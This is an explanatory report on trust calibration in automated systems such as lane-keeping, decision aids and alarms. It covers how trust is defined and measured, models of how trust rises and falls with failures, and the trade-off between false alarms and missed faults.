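# Trust calibration in automated systems and the design of consistent signals

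## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in an automated system matches what the system can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field began studying it in the 1980s with operators of automated equipment, and others have since applied it to driving, medical diagnosis and AI assistants.

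A driver using lane-keeping on a motorway has to decide every few seconds whether to keep watching the road or glance down at a phone. The system may hold its lane for hours on fresh markings in dry weather, but it may lose the lines with little warning on a patched road in heavy rain. The driver cannot inspect the camera or the software, and has to rely on memories of earlier drives, a dashboard icon, the feel of the wheel and perhaps something a salesman said. A driver who looks away on the patched road trusts the system too much, while one who fights the wheel on the good road trusts it too little and gets little benefit from it.

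Both errors have caused damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much later work adopts, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so reduced their benefit.

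### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, for Lee and See, is an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter. Nobody needs to trust a lane-keeping system in a parked car. Reliance is behaviour, the act of letting the system steer or of following its advice. (Researchers who study alarms use the word more narrowly, for doing nothing because no alarm has sounded, and use compliance for acting as an alarm directs.)

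Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying. Lee and See separate trust from intention and behaviour for a practical reason. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also interfere. If "trust" meant the behaviour, it would combine all these causes, and nobody could tell which one had produced a given failure.

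Lee and See (2004) trace the word "calibration" to Bonnie Muir's 1987 paper on trust and decision aids, and to later work by John Lee and Neville Moray. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), Muir advised designers to make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give users explicit criteria for judging it, help them divide the work between themselves and the machine, and correct trust that has gone wrong on a particular point.

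In 1997, ten years after Muir, Parasuraman and Riley named the ways that behaviour towards automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, not users, and occurs when they automate a function without regard for the effect on the person left in charge.

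Lee and See plot a person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is undertrust (they write "distrust"), which may lead to disuse.

A person's trust can fall on the diagonal on average and still be badly wrong in particular situations. Suppose lane-keeping copes unaided with 99 of every 100 stretches of motorway and 70 of every 100 stretches of patched country road. A driver who guesses 86 and 83 has the average right, at 84.5, but underestimates the system on the motorway and overestimates it on the country road. This trust has poor resolution, because it differs by only 3 points between roads where capability differs by 29. Lee and See use a separate term, specificity, for trust that attaches to a particular function or mode, or that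 follows capability from moment to moment. The two ideas are closely related, so this report uses resolution for both, to mean how finely a person's trust follows differences in reliability between situations or between parts of a system.

### Performance, process and purpose

Following earlier work by Lee and Moray, Lee and See describe three possible grounds for a driver's trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, now and in the past, such as how often it has kept the lane. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the driver is using it as they intended.

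The grounds for trust differ in how well they help a person predict a system's performance in new conditions. A driver who has seen the system work well for a thousand kilometres without snow has learned little about how it will work in snow. A driver who knows that the system finds painted lines in a camera image can predict trouble in snow without having experienced it, and one who has read that the makers meant it for motorways has a reason to switch it off in town. Trust based on performance alone tends to gain resolution through failures, some of them serious.

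People also infer one ground for trust from another, for example that the mechanism must be sound because the behaviour is good, or that the behaviour will be good because of the maker's intent. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with what people see. They cite management research in which a gap between the intentions a manager conveys and the manager's actions has an especially bad effect. They also report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds and volatile when it rests on one. Much of this evidence concerns trust between people, and Lee and See acknowledge difficulties in extending it to machines by analogy.

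### Signals, and two meanings of consistency

All three grounds reach the user through signals. A signal is anything people read as information about a system, whether or not a designer intended it. A dashboard icon is a signal, and so is an automated car slowing down as it nears a crossing. An external display is the set of lights, symbols or text an automated vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. A confidence display shows the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right in the present case. A partial signal shows only part of the state the user needs to know, such as an icon that shows that lane-keeping is on but not whether the camera can detect the lane lines. A signal's modality is the sense or form through which people receive it: sight, sound, touch or language.

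Designers often say that signals should be consistent, which can mean either that several signals point to the same conclusion at the same moment (agreement) or that one signal stands for the same thing every time and on every device (stable meaning). Signals might agree, for example, when the icon is green, the wheel is firm, and no chime has sounded. Either kind of consistency can fail without the other. A green icon and a rising chime may both indicate that lane-keeping is active, while in the driver's other car green means only that the system is available. A lamp may have had one fixed meaning for years and still contradict what the car is doing. Redundancy, which is giving the same message through more than one signal, produces agreement when everything works but doesn't make the meaning of each signal more stable.

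### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers describing attempts to calibrate trust, some of them containing several studies. Sixteen studies used the same established questionnaire, others used a range of published scales, and some asked a single improvised question. Many of the scales contain separate items for performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analysed them separately. Two teams that did found that the same intervention affected the three differently.

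Measuring calibration requires a measure of the system's reliability as well as a trust score. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, criticizes much research for still treating trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and something else. The nine-item questionnaire of Beltrão and colleagues, for example, measures only trust. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police work and 227 about paying by face, each after a short video, and compared their questionnaire scores with their answers to a simpler question about how much they trusted the technology. From this comparison they derived bands on a five-point scale, with 2.30 or less as undertrust, 3.61 or more as overtrust, and the range between as adequate. They did not measure how reliable either technology was, so their bands would class a person who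 completely trusts a flawless system as overtrusting it. They call the bands a first guide to a person's general readiness to trust, not a norm, and the bands support little more than that.

Most experiments do better than this, because the researchers control the system's reliability. The usual method in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues is to give people a more reliable and a less reliable system and check that the first gets the higher trust rating. This shows only whether people rank the systems correctly. If they give a 90 per cent reliable aid a 6 out of 7 and a 60 per cent reliable one a 5, the order is right, but the 5 may still be far too high. Some researchers correlate ratings with reliability instead. This comes closer to measuring calibration, but a person whose trust changes too much whenever reliability changes can still score well.

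### Reliance behaviour, and a case with 100 decisions

The other common approach is to watch what people do. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could work out the best number of images to hand over. Depending on the aid's reliability, handing over 18 might count as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. This approach gives researchers a right answer to compare behavior with. Its weakness, which Lee and See foresaw, is that a participant may hand over 18 images to save work, without trusting the aid much.

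Research on AI advice more commonly uses a cruder measure, which is how often people follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to go beyond this measure. It uses a definition of appropriate reliance from earlier work, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The rate at which people follow advice does not separate over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

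Suppose an aid advises whether to search each of 100 scanned bags, and it is right about 80 of them. Anna and Ben each follow its advice 80 times.

| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Share of correct advice accepted | Share of wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 95% | 80% |

Anna follows correct and wrong advice at the same rate, four times in five. Ben follows nearly all the correct advice and rejects most of the wrong advice. Each bag needs a yes or no answer, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. Anna therefore gets 64 + 4 = 68 bags right, and Ben gets 76 + 16 = 92.

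Someone who always followed the aid would score 80, which is higher than Anna's score. But if trust is measured by behaviour, Anna looks calibrated and the blind follower does not, because the aid is right 80 per cent of the time and she follows it 80 per cent of the time. Ben also follows it 80 per cent of the time. If both said that the aid is right about four times in five, they would also appear perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire. They differ in resolution, which only the two shares on the right of the table show.

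In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of how New York's courts regulate AI, Williams (2026) calls for measuring the same two rates for legal software. He holds that the second, the share of wrong output that people catch, matters most, but notes that it hardly captures errors of omission. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the draft shows that the software left out a controlling precedent, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

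The two shares also don't measure whether a user agreed because of the aid. Ben may have given the same answer on many bags without it. Experimenters deal with this by having people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in steps. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field experiments in the 96 papers they reviewed, so we mostly have to extrapolate to how professionals use a tool they have had for years.

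Calibrated trust does not by itself determine whether a user should rely on an aid, because the user's own skill also matters. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises earlier methods for considering only how likely the AI is to be right, and not how likely the person is. If the aid is right about 80 per cent of bags of a certain kind and an experienced screener is right about 90 per cent, the screener should prefer their own answer if they have only the two answers to go on, even when their trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated.

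### The signed gap

A more ambitious measure puts trust and reliability on one scale and subtracts. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this while a person works with it. At each step, the software estimates the user's trust, H, and the system's trustworthiness, M, both between 0 and 1, and computes the gap H − M. If the gap is smaller in size than a chosen threshold, the user counts as well calibrated. A larger positive gap counts as overtrust and a larger negative one as undertrust. Unlike the other measures, this one has a sign, which shows which way a correction should go.

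Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, 144 steps in all, and every session began in undertrust, mostly because of how the team set the starting values rather than anything about the users. M started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a broad knowledge test. H was each participant's rescaled score on a seven-point questionnaire, and it averaged 0.658. To begin a hiring session as calibrated, a participant would have had to average about 6.1 out of 7 on the questionnaire before seeing the chatbot do anything.

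A hidden observer adjusted M when a fault entered an answer, before the participant had read that answer, so the log of one legal session shows a large overtrust gap of 0.384 before the participant could have known of the fault. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal work, where they judged the risk highest, but the legal sessions crossed it least often. About 85 per cent of the weight in H comes from whether the participant accepted the latest answer, which again confuses trust with reliance. The team reports nearly all of these problems and concedes that nobody has shown the two scales to be comparable. Subtracting one score from the other is meaningful only if 0.7 on the trust scale represents the same amount as 0.7 on the trustworthiness scale. The cleanest way to make the scales comparable is to ask people what percentage of similar cases the aid will get right, and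 compare their answer with a counted percentage.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticised the whole programme, partly for how it measures trust. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, by varying how good the system is and counting how often people follow it. Anna's case supports this criticism, because her trust counts as calibrated by that measure even though her reliance is far from appropriate.

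Defenders of calibrated trust can accept this criticism and keep the concept by measuring people's confidence in a system separately from their reliance on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped calibrate people's confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Counting only how often people agreed with the system would have shown almost no effect. Williams distinguishes the two more sharply, using "calibration" only for the match between a lawyer's confidence in a tool and what the tool can do, and measuring the decision to rely on it with two separate rates.

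The deeper complaint is that calibration suits only some decisions, because judging whether trust matches trustworthiness requires knowing which outputs were correct. Benk and Sokol think this requirement is reasonable in what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options and possible outcomes are known, but not in large worlds, where people are still working out what they want and what could happen. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes that path, which has no trees for shelter, then slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but that tells us almost nothing about whether the decision was good. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back, or asked somebody who knew the mountain. Delegating to a tool is only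 one way of handling uncertainty, and a calibration score cannot show whether it was the right one.

I think resolution only partly covers the hiker's case. It implies that the hiker should have trusted the tool about distance and not about safety, but it assumes the hiker had already recognized that shelter was the question, which was the hard part.

The reply does narrow the dispute, though. The tool gave a sound answer to the question it was given, but that question was poorly chosen.

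Delayed outcomes are a more tractable problem than ill-defined goals. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that when a strategy's outcome is years away, people can calibrate their reliance by checking assumptions and the quality of evidence in the near term. This gives defenders of calibration something to measure, but they have to trust that good assumptions lead to good outcomes. Benk and Sokol face a similar difficulty. They would judge decisions by the process behind them, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They object to researchers applying calibration well beyond the problems it suits, but they don't want to abolish it.

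This criticism is more serious for some systems than for others. An observer can tell within seconds whether lane-keeping held the lane, whether an alarm was false, or whether a car stopped for a pedestrian. But it may never be clear whether a company was right to enter a new market on an AI model's advice, so anyone who reports a calibration score for that kind of advice should explain what they counted as the correct answer.

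## How trust rises, falls and recovers with experience

A driver revises their trust in lane-keeping from one stretch of road to the next. They start with an expectation, which comes from advertising, friends, earlier cars and a general readiness to trust machines. If the system keeps the lane better than they expected, their trust rises a little, and if it does worse, their trust falls. They then decide whether to leave it on for the next stretch. A driver who switches it off no longer sees its successes or failures, so they can't learn from them.

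Experimenters have people rate their trust many times during a task, because a single questionnaire at the end doesn't show how trust changed along the way. Two people may give the same final rating even though one has grown steadily more trusting and the other has just seen a failure.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published an influential experiment on how trust in automation changes with experience in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while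 the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Moray, Lee (1992) found that a fault reduced trust over several trials rather than all at once. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust as a time series, in which trust after one trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault occurred.

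In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators used automatic controls when their trust in them exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust in an automatically controlled pump from 8 to 6. The operator whose self-confidence is 5 will leave the pump on automatic, and the one whose self-confidence is 7 will switch to manual.

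In one of the thesis experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. The bias terms contributed to these high figures, so the figures don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. A further experiment linked the biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

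Lee also found that operators checked a controller more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray reported the same pattern in 1996. An operator who leaves a distrusted pump on automatic and watches it closely will see the successes that could restore trust, but one who takes over by hand will not.

### A counting model

A simple formula captures much of this process:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds to a and each failure adds to b. Both start above zero, at values that represent what the person expected before using the system. Larger starting values represent a firmer expectation, which takes more evidence to change.

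A driver with a = 9 and b = 1 has a trust of 0.90. Each success adds 1 to a, but each failure adds 3 to b because this driver weighs failures more heavily.

| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| After 9 successes in a row | 18 | 4 | 0.82 |
| After 27 successes in a row | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |

One failure thus takes 27 successes to undo. If the failure had added only 1 to b, trust would have fallen to 0.82, and nine successes would have restored it.

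A failure lowers trust less when the driver has more experience. A driver with ten times the history, a = 90 and b = 10, also starts with a trust of 0.90, but the same failure lowers it only to 90/103, or 0.87.

When a person gives failures more weight than successes, their trust stays below the system's reliability even after long experience. Over a long period with a system of reliability r, trust settles at r / (r + w(1 − r)), where w is the weight of a failure relative to a success. When w is 1, trust settles at r and the person is well calibrated. When w is 3, trust in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75, and further experience will not correct it. For that person's trust to settle at 0.90, the system would have to succeed 27 times out of 28.

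Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a model of this form. They treat trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution from 0 to 1, with mean a / (a + b). For each person, they estimate the starting values of a and b and separate weights for successes and failures. Their data came from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector helped with the search and was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

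To predict a new person's trust, the model used that person's first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model. Guo and Yang tested a version of the older model restricted to the drones' record of success and failure. Their own model fitted some people badly, including four who reported almost no trust throughout and others whose ratings kept rising and falling.

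*TIP* (2023) extends the same formula to teams of people and robots. A person's a and b can change through a teammate's experience with a robot as well as their own, assuming teammates report their trust truthfully.

A single a and b cannot represent resolution, because they produce the same level of trust on every road and in all weather. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative model that can. It stores each experience as a separate memory of the situation, the choice and the outcome. To assess a new situation, it blends the outcomes of past ones, giving more weight to those that are similar, recent or frequent. Each past encounter adds t^−d to the strength of a memory, where t is the time since the encounter and d is the rate of decay. With d at 0.5, an encounter 25 minutes ago adds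 a fifth as much as one a minute ago.

Lebiere and colleagues compared this model with people searching aerial images for a target. On each trial, participants chose between an automated aid that answered immediately but was right only 70 per cent of the time and a human commander who was always right but took five seconds. The model's choices matched theirs well, and its internal estimate of the aid's reliability was close to their ratings.

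### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Researchers often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Lee and Moray's plant seems to support this, but it had only two faults in 50 trials, so each fault was also a surprise. Yang and colleagues tested the claim with more frequent failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then 40 pairs, each with a picture from the series and a new one. For each pair, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

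Wrong recommendations changed trust about three times as much as correct ones. When a participant's first and final choices were both right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points on average and a correct one raised it by 1.2. When both choices were wrong, the drop was 4.2 points and the rise was 1.6.

That ratio is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks. Even if failures and successes have equal weight, a failure moves trust further than a success does whenever trust is above one half, because trust then has more room to fall than to rise. At a = 9 and b = 1, a success of weight 1 raises trust by 0.009 and a failure of weight 1 lowers it by 0.082, nine times as much.

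Yang's three groups finished with average ratings of 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6, or about 71 overall. At that level, equal weights would make a failure lower trust 2.4 times as much as a success raises it. The observed ratios, 2.6 and 3.1, imply that a failure had only 1.1 to 1.3 times the weight of a success. Putting the final ratings into the long-run formula gives another rough estimate, with weights of about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 for the three groups. Both calculations treat a rating of 71 as if it meant 71 per cent, and the second assumes that trust had settled after 40 trials. Both still put the weight above 1 and well below the 3 in the worked example.

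Guo and Yang's model is better suited to this question because it estimates the weights people give to successes and failures separately from their level of trust. They found that most of their participants gave failures more weight. So trust does fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, as is popularly claimed, but much of that difference would appear even in a person who weighted every outcome equally.

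Trust can also grow overall when each failure lowers it more than each success raises it, because successes are usually far more common. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) made simulated people respond more strongly to failures than to successes. Their total gains in trust still exceeded their losses while the robots could keep repairing trust. The study had no human participants, and the simulation produced its highest trust in a scenario where only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded. This suggests that its repair process restored trust far too easily.

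The size of the loss also depends on the outcome of the error, not only on the system's performance. In Yang's experiment, some participants chose correctly at first and then saw a wrong recommendation. Those who followed it and got the answer wrong lost 5.0 points of trust, while those who kept their own answer lost 3.7. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, but people lost less trust when it did no harm. That they still lost some agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output.

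Participants' own ability also affected trust. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had first chosen wrongly and needed the help, and by 1.2 points when they had already been right.

### Early failures and changing reliability

In the counting model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. Ten failures and ninety successes produce the same trust whether the failures come first or last. The memory model gives more weight to recent events, so the effect of an early failure should fade. Neither model explains why a bad start might do lasting damage.

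Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues reversed the order of good and bad performance in a 2024 study in *Human Factors*. Participants judged whether a grid of coloured squares contained more blue or more orange. The proportions were 51 to 49 and the grid appeared for only 1.2 seconds, so an automated recommendation could help. Over six blocks of 50 trials, one group of 53 people used an aid that improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliability, and another group of 45 used one that declined from 100 to 50 per cent. Each aid gave 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

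Trust fell in both groups. The group with the declining aid began with higher trust, and their trust fell after a delay, which is roughly what a well-calibrated person would do. The group with the improving aid trusted it less and less as it got better, and their trust did not rise even in the last block, when the aid was perfect. Their accuracy still improved, so they were probably following at least some of its advice.

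The researchers then recruited 49 more people, whose aid began at 70 per cent reliability, reached 100 per cent in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that a system that will improve with use should be reasonably reliable before people start using it. They suggest a target of about 70 per cent, which may vary with the application.

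Participants never learned which recommendations were correct, and could compare the aid only with their own impression of a very difficult image. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time without help would agree with a perfect aid on only 70 per cent of trials, and with a useless one on 50 per cent, so an improvement from useless to perfect would look much smaller than it was. The lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the group that started at 70 per cent had none either and did become more trustful. But that group took part in a later experiment, so the researchers did not assign people at random to the two starting points. The results suggest that a very poor start can prevent trust from recovering, but they don't establish 70 per cent as a threshold.

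Better-calibrated trust did not lead to better use of the aid, either. The group that started at 70 per cent was between 80 and 85 per cent accurate throughout, even in three blocks where following every recommendation would have given a perfect score.

Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, studied early failure in a driving simulator. Sixty-one drivers took a 35-minute automated drive on a motorway. At one point the lane markings disappeared for 350 metres and the car zigzagged, moving up to 1.2 metres sideways. This happened one minute after the start for some drivers and near the end for the others. Between those two points, the car handled roadworks, a slow truck and a crossing deer correctly.

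The team combined this difference with a second one, the accuracy of a strip of coloured light around the cockpit. Green meant that all was normal, and orange meant that the car had detected a possible problem. The light was accurate for half the drivers. For the rest, it turned orange four times for no reason and stayed green when the car met the truck and the deer.

Drivers who saw the early failure recovered some trust by the next rating, six minutes later, but gained no more after that. Trust among drivers who saw the late failure kept rising until it happened. Among drivers with accurate lights, those who saw the late failure rated their trust 7.65 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who saw the early one. The team found no such difference among drivers with inaccurate lights.

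For most of the drive, though, this compares people who had seen a failure with people who had not. The closing questionnaire is a fairer test of timing, because by then everyone had seen the car zigzag. Among drivers who were wary of automation beforehand and had accurate lights, average trust was 52.0 after an early failure and 69.7 after a late one. With inaccurate lights, the averages after early and late failures respectively were 65.1 and 69.4 for wary drivers, and 80.2 and 80.0 for more trusting drivers. Each of these groups had only seven to nine people. An early failure may lastingly reduce trust among people who already have doubts, but this experiment is too small to settle it.

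The inaccurate lights had no clear effect on trust, although drivers noticed that something was wrong. When the light turned orange for no reason, they rated their understanding of the car 16 to 25 points lower than in normal driving under a green light. Some said afterwards that the car must have detected something they had missed. Drivers seem to have judged the car mainly by how it drove.

### Telling people about failures beforehand

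Most drivers in Manchon's study did not know why the car had zigzagged and were surprised to learn that it needed lane markings. If they had known, they could have distrusted it only on roads with poor markings.

Researchers at Ulm University tested the value of such knowledge in 2019 with two simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people rode in an automated car that overtook other vehicles on a motorway. For 16 of them the system malfunctioned halfway through: the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and was back at 5.74 after the next successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre they trusted the car about as much as people who had seen no malfunction. (Pedestrians' recovery after a vehicle's external display fails is a separate matter, which belongs with the evidence on those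 displays.)

Trust also dipped when the car reached its limits and issued a takeover request, even though these requests were part of the design. It recovered after the first request. After a second request near the end of the drive, it fell again and had not recovered by the last rating.

Before the drive in the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 47 participants that large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors with reflections and glare, and that the car might then make a safe emergency stop. These participants also experienced such a stop in practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

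| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before the malfunction | Just after | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief information only | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The malfunction lowered the uninformed group's score by 0.47 points and the informed group's by 0.08. The groups had 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's drop separately, not the difference between the two drops. The informed group received both an explanation and a rehearsal, so the experiment also can't show which of them helped.

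People who received the explanation began the drive with an average trust of 5.19, against 5.33 for the rest. This difference was well within chance, so there is little sign that the warning worked by lowering trust in advance and leaving less to lose when the malfunction came. Informed drivers may instead have concluded that the car had trouble with white trucks, not that it was unreliable in general. That would be a gain in resolution, but confirming it would require separate trust ratings for driving near white trucks and driving elsewhere. Unlike a confidence display, which covers a single case, a warning like this covers a whole type of situation.

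An explanation given beforehand is most likely to protect trust when it names a cause that the user can recognise on the road and the failure is harmless, as it was at Ulm. Explanations given after a failure have a weaker record. Kalluri summarises research by Esterwood and Robert in which robots' apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three violations. Protecting trust is also not always desirable. If a system fails for many reasons and its makers explain only one, users may excuse failures that should make them more careful.

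### Whether an AI gains trust by correcting an expert

When a person and a machine work together, one can succeed by catching the other's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the version, the adviser found the mistake using a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an assistant that monitored everything and flagged the error automatically. Every student finished with a correct schedule.

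The adviser's mistake still reduced trust and made people less willing to use the adviser again. Without an AI, average trust in the adviser was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser could ask the AI for help, the figures were 83.3 and 67.3. The drop was smaller with the AI, but the difference was not reliable. Catching the mistake did not measurably raise trust in the AI.

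Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human adviser responsible because they deal with that person. The counting model offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. People who already expect an AI to check course rules correctly will learn little from seeing it do so once. In the worked example, one success raised trust only from 0.90 to 0.91. Even in Yang's experiment, where people gave extra credit for help they needed, a correct recommendation raised trust by less than 2 points out of 100. A study the size of Kim's would probably miss a change that small.

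The AI in this experiment was also right every time it intervened, and each participant saw only one session. Students who saw it catch some errors and miss others over a whole term would have much more reason to revise their trust in it.

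## False alarms, missed faults and distrust that spreads between devices

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent during a fault (a miss). People have reason to doubt the next alarm after a false alarm and the next silence after a miss, so a single level of trust can't describe how they should respond. The counting model would not capture this difference, because it would treat both simply as failures.

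### The alarm threshold

Most alarms compare a measurement, such as the temperature of a bearing, with a threshold, and go off when the measurement crosses it. The temperature varies even in a healthy bearing, and some faults barely change it, so readings from healthy and faulty bearings overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better sensor, or a better analysis of its readings, can reduce both false alarms and missed faults.

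Suppose an alarm monitors a machine for 10,000 periods, and a fault occurs in 1 per cent of them. The table shows the same alarm at three thresholds, assuming that healthy and faulty readings follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Faults detected (of 100) | False alarms (in 9,900 healthy periods) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| Middle | 95 | 495 | 16% |
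| Low | 99 | 1,660 | 6% |

At the middle threshold, the alarm detects 95 per cent of faults and sounds in only 5 per cent of healthy periods. That seems like a good alarm, yet 495 of its 590 alarms are false, because healthy periods outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. If faults occurred in only 0.1 per cent of periods, the same alarm would detect 9 or 10 faults and give about 500 false alarms, so about 2 per cent of its alarms would be true. The general formula is

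share of alarms that are true = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is how often faults occur (the base rate), h is the share of faults the alarm detects, and f is the share of healthy periods in which it sounds.

People find this calculation much easier with counts than with percentages. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The physicians answered correctly in 10 per cent of cases when they had probabilities, and in 46 per cent when they had counts.

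An alarm that is usually false may still be worth responding to. If the alarm is the operator's only information and 16 per cent of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile whenever ignoring a real fault would do more than about five times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. If only 2 per cent are true, ignoring the fault would have to do about 53 times as much harm. Fires and mid-air collisions are easily that harmful, so designers often set alarm thresholds low. This reasoning assumes that people will keep responding.

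### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing while it is silent. In his analysis, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are safe. If a device gives many false alarms but never misses a fault, the operator should doubt its alarms but can safely do other work while it is silent. If a device misses faults but never gives a false alarm, the operator should act on every alarm at once and keep checking for faults while it is silent.

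*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested whether people do this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left an allowed range that changed every 30 seconds. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, while the others heard a voice when an automated aid detected a failure.

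One group had a perfect aid. Another group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the last group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60 per cent of trials, and participants knew beforehand which kind of error to expect. An alarm from the first imperfect aid was correct 56 per cent of the time, as was silence from the second.

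Misses affected only reliance. When the miss-prone aid did sound, participants responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). When it was silent, they steered less accurately than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were looking at the gauge.

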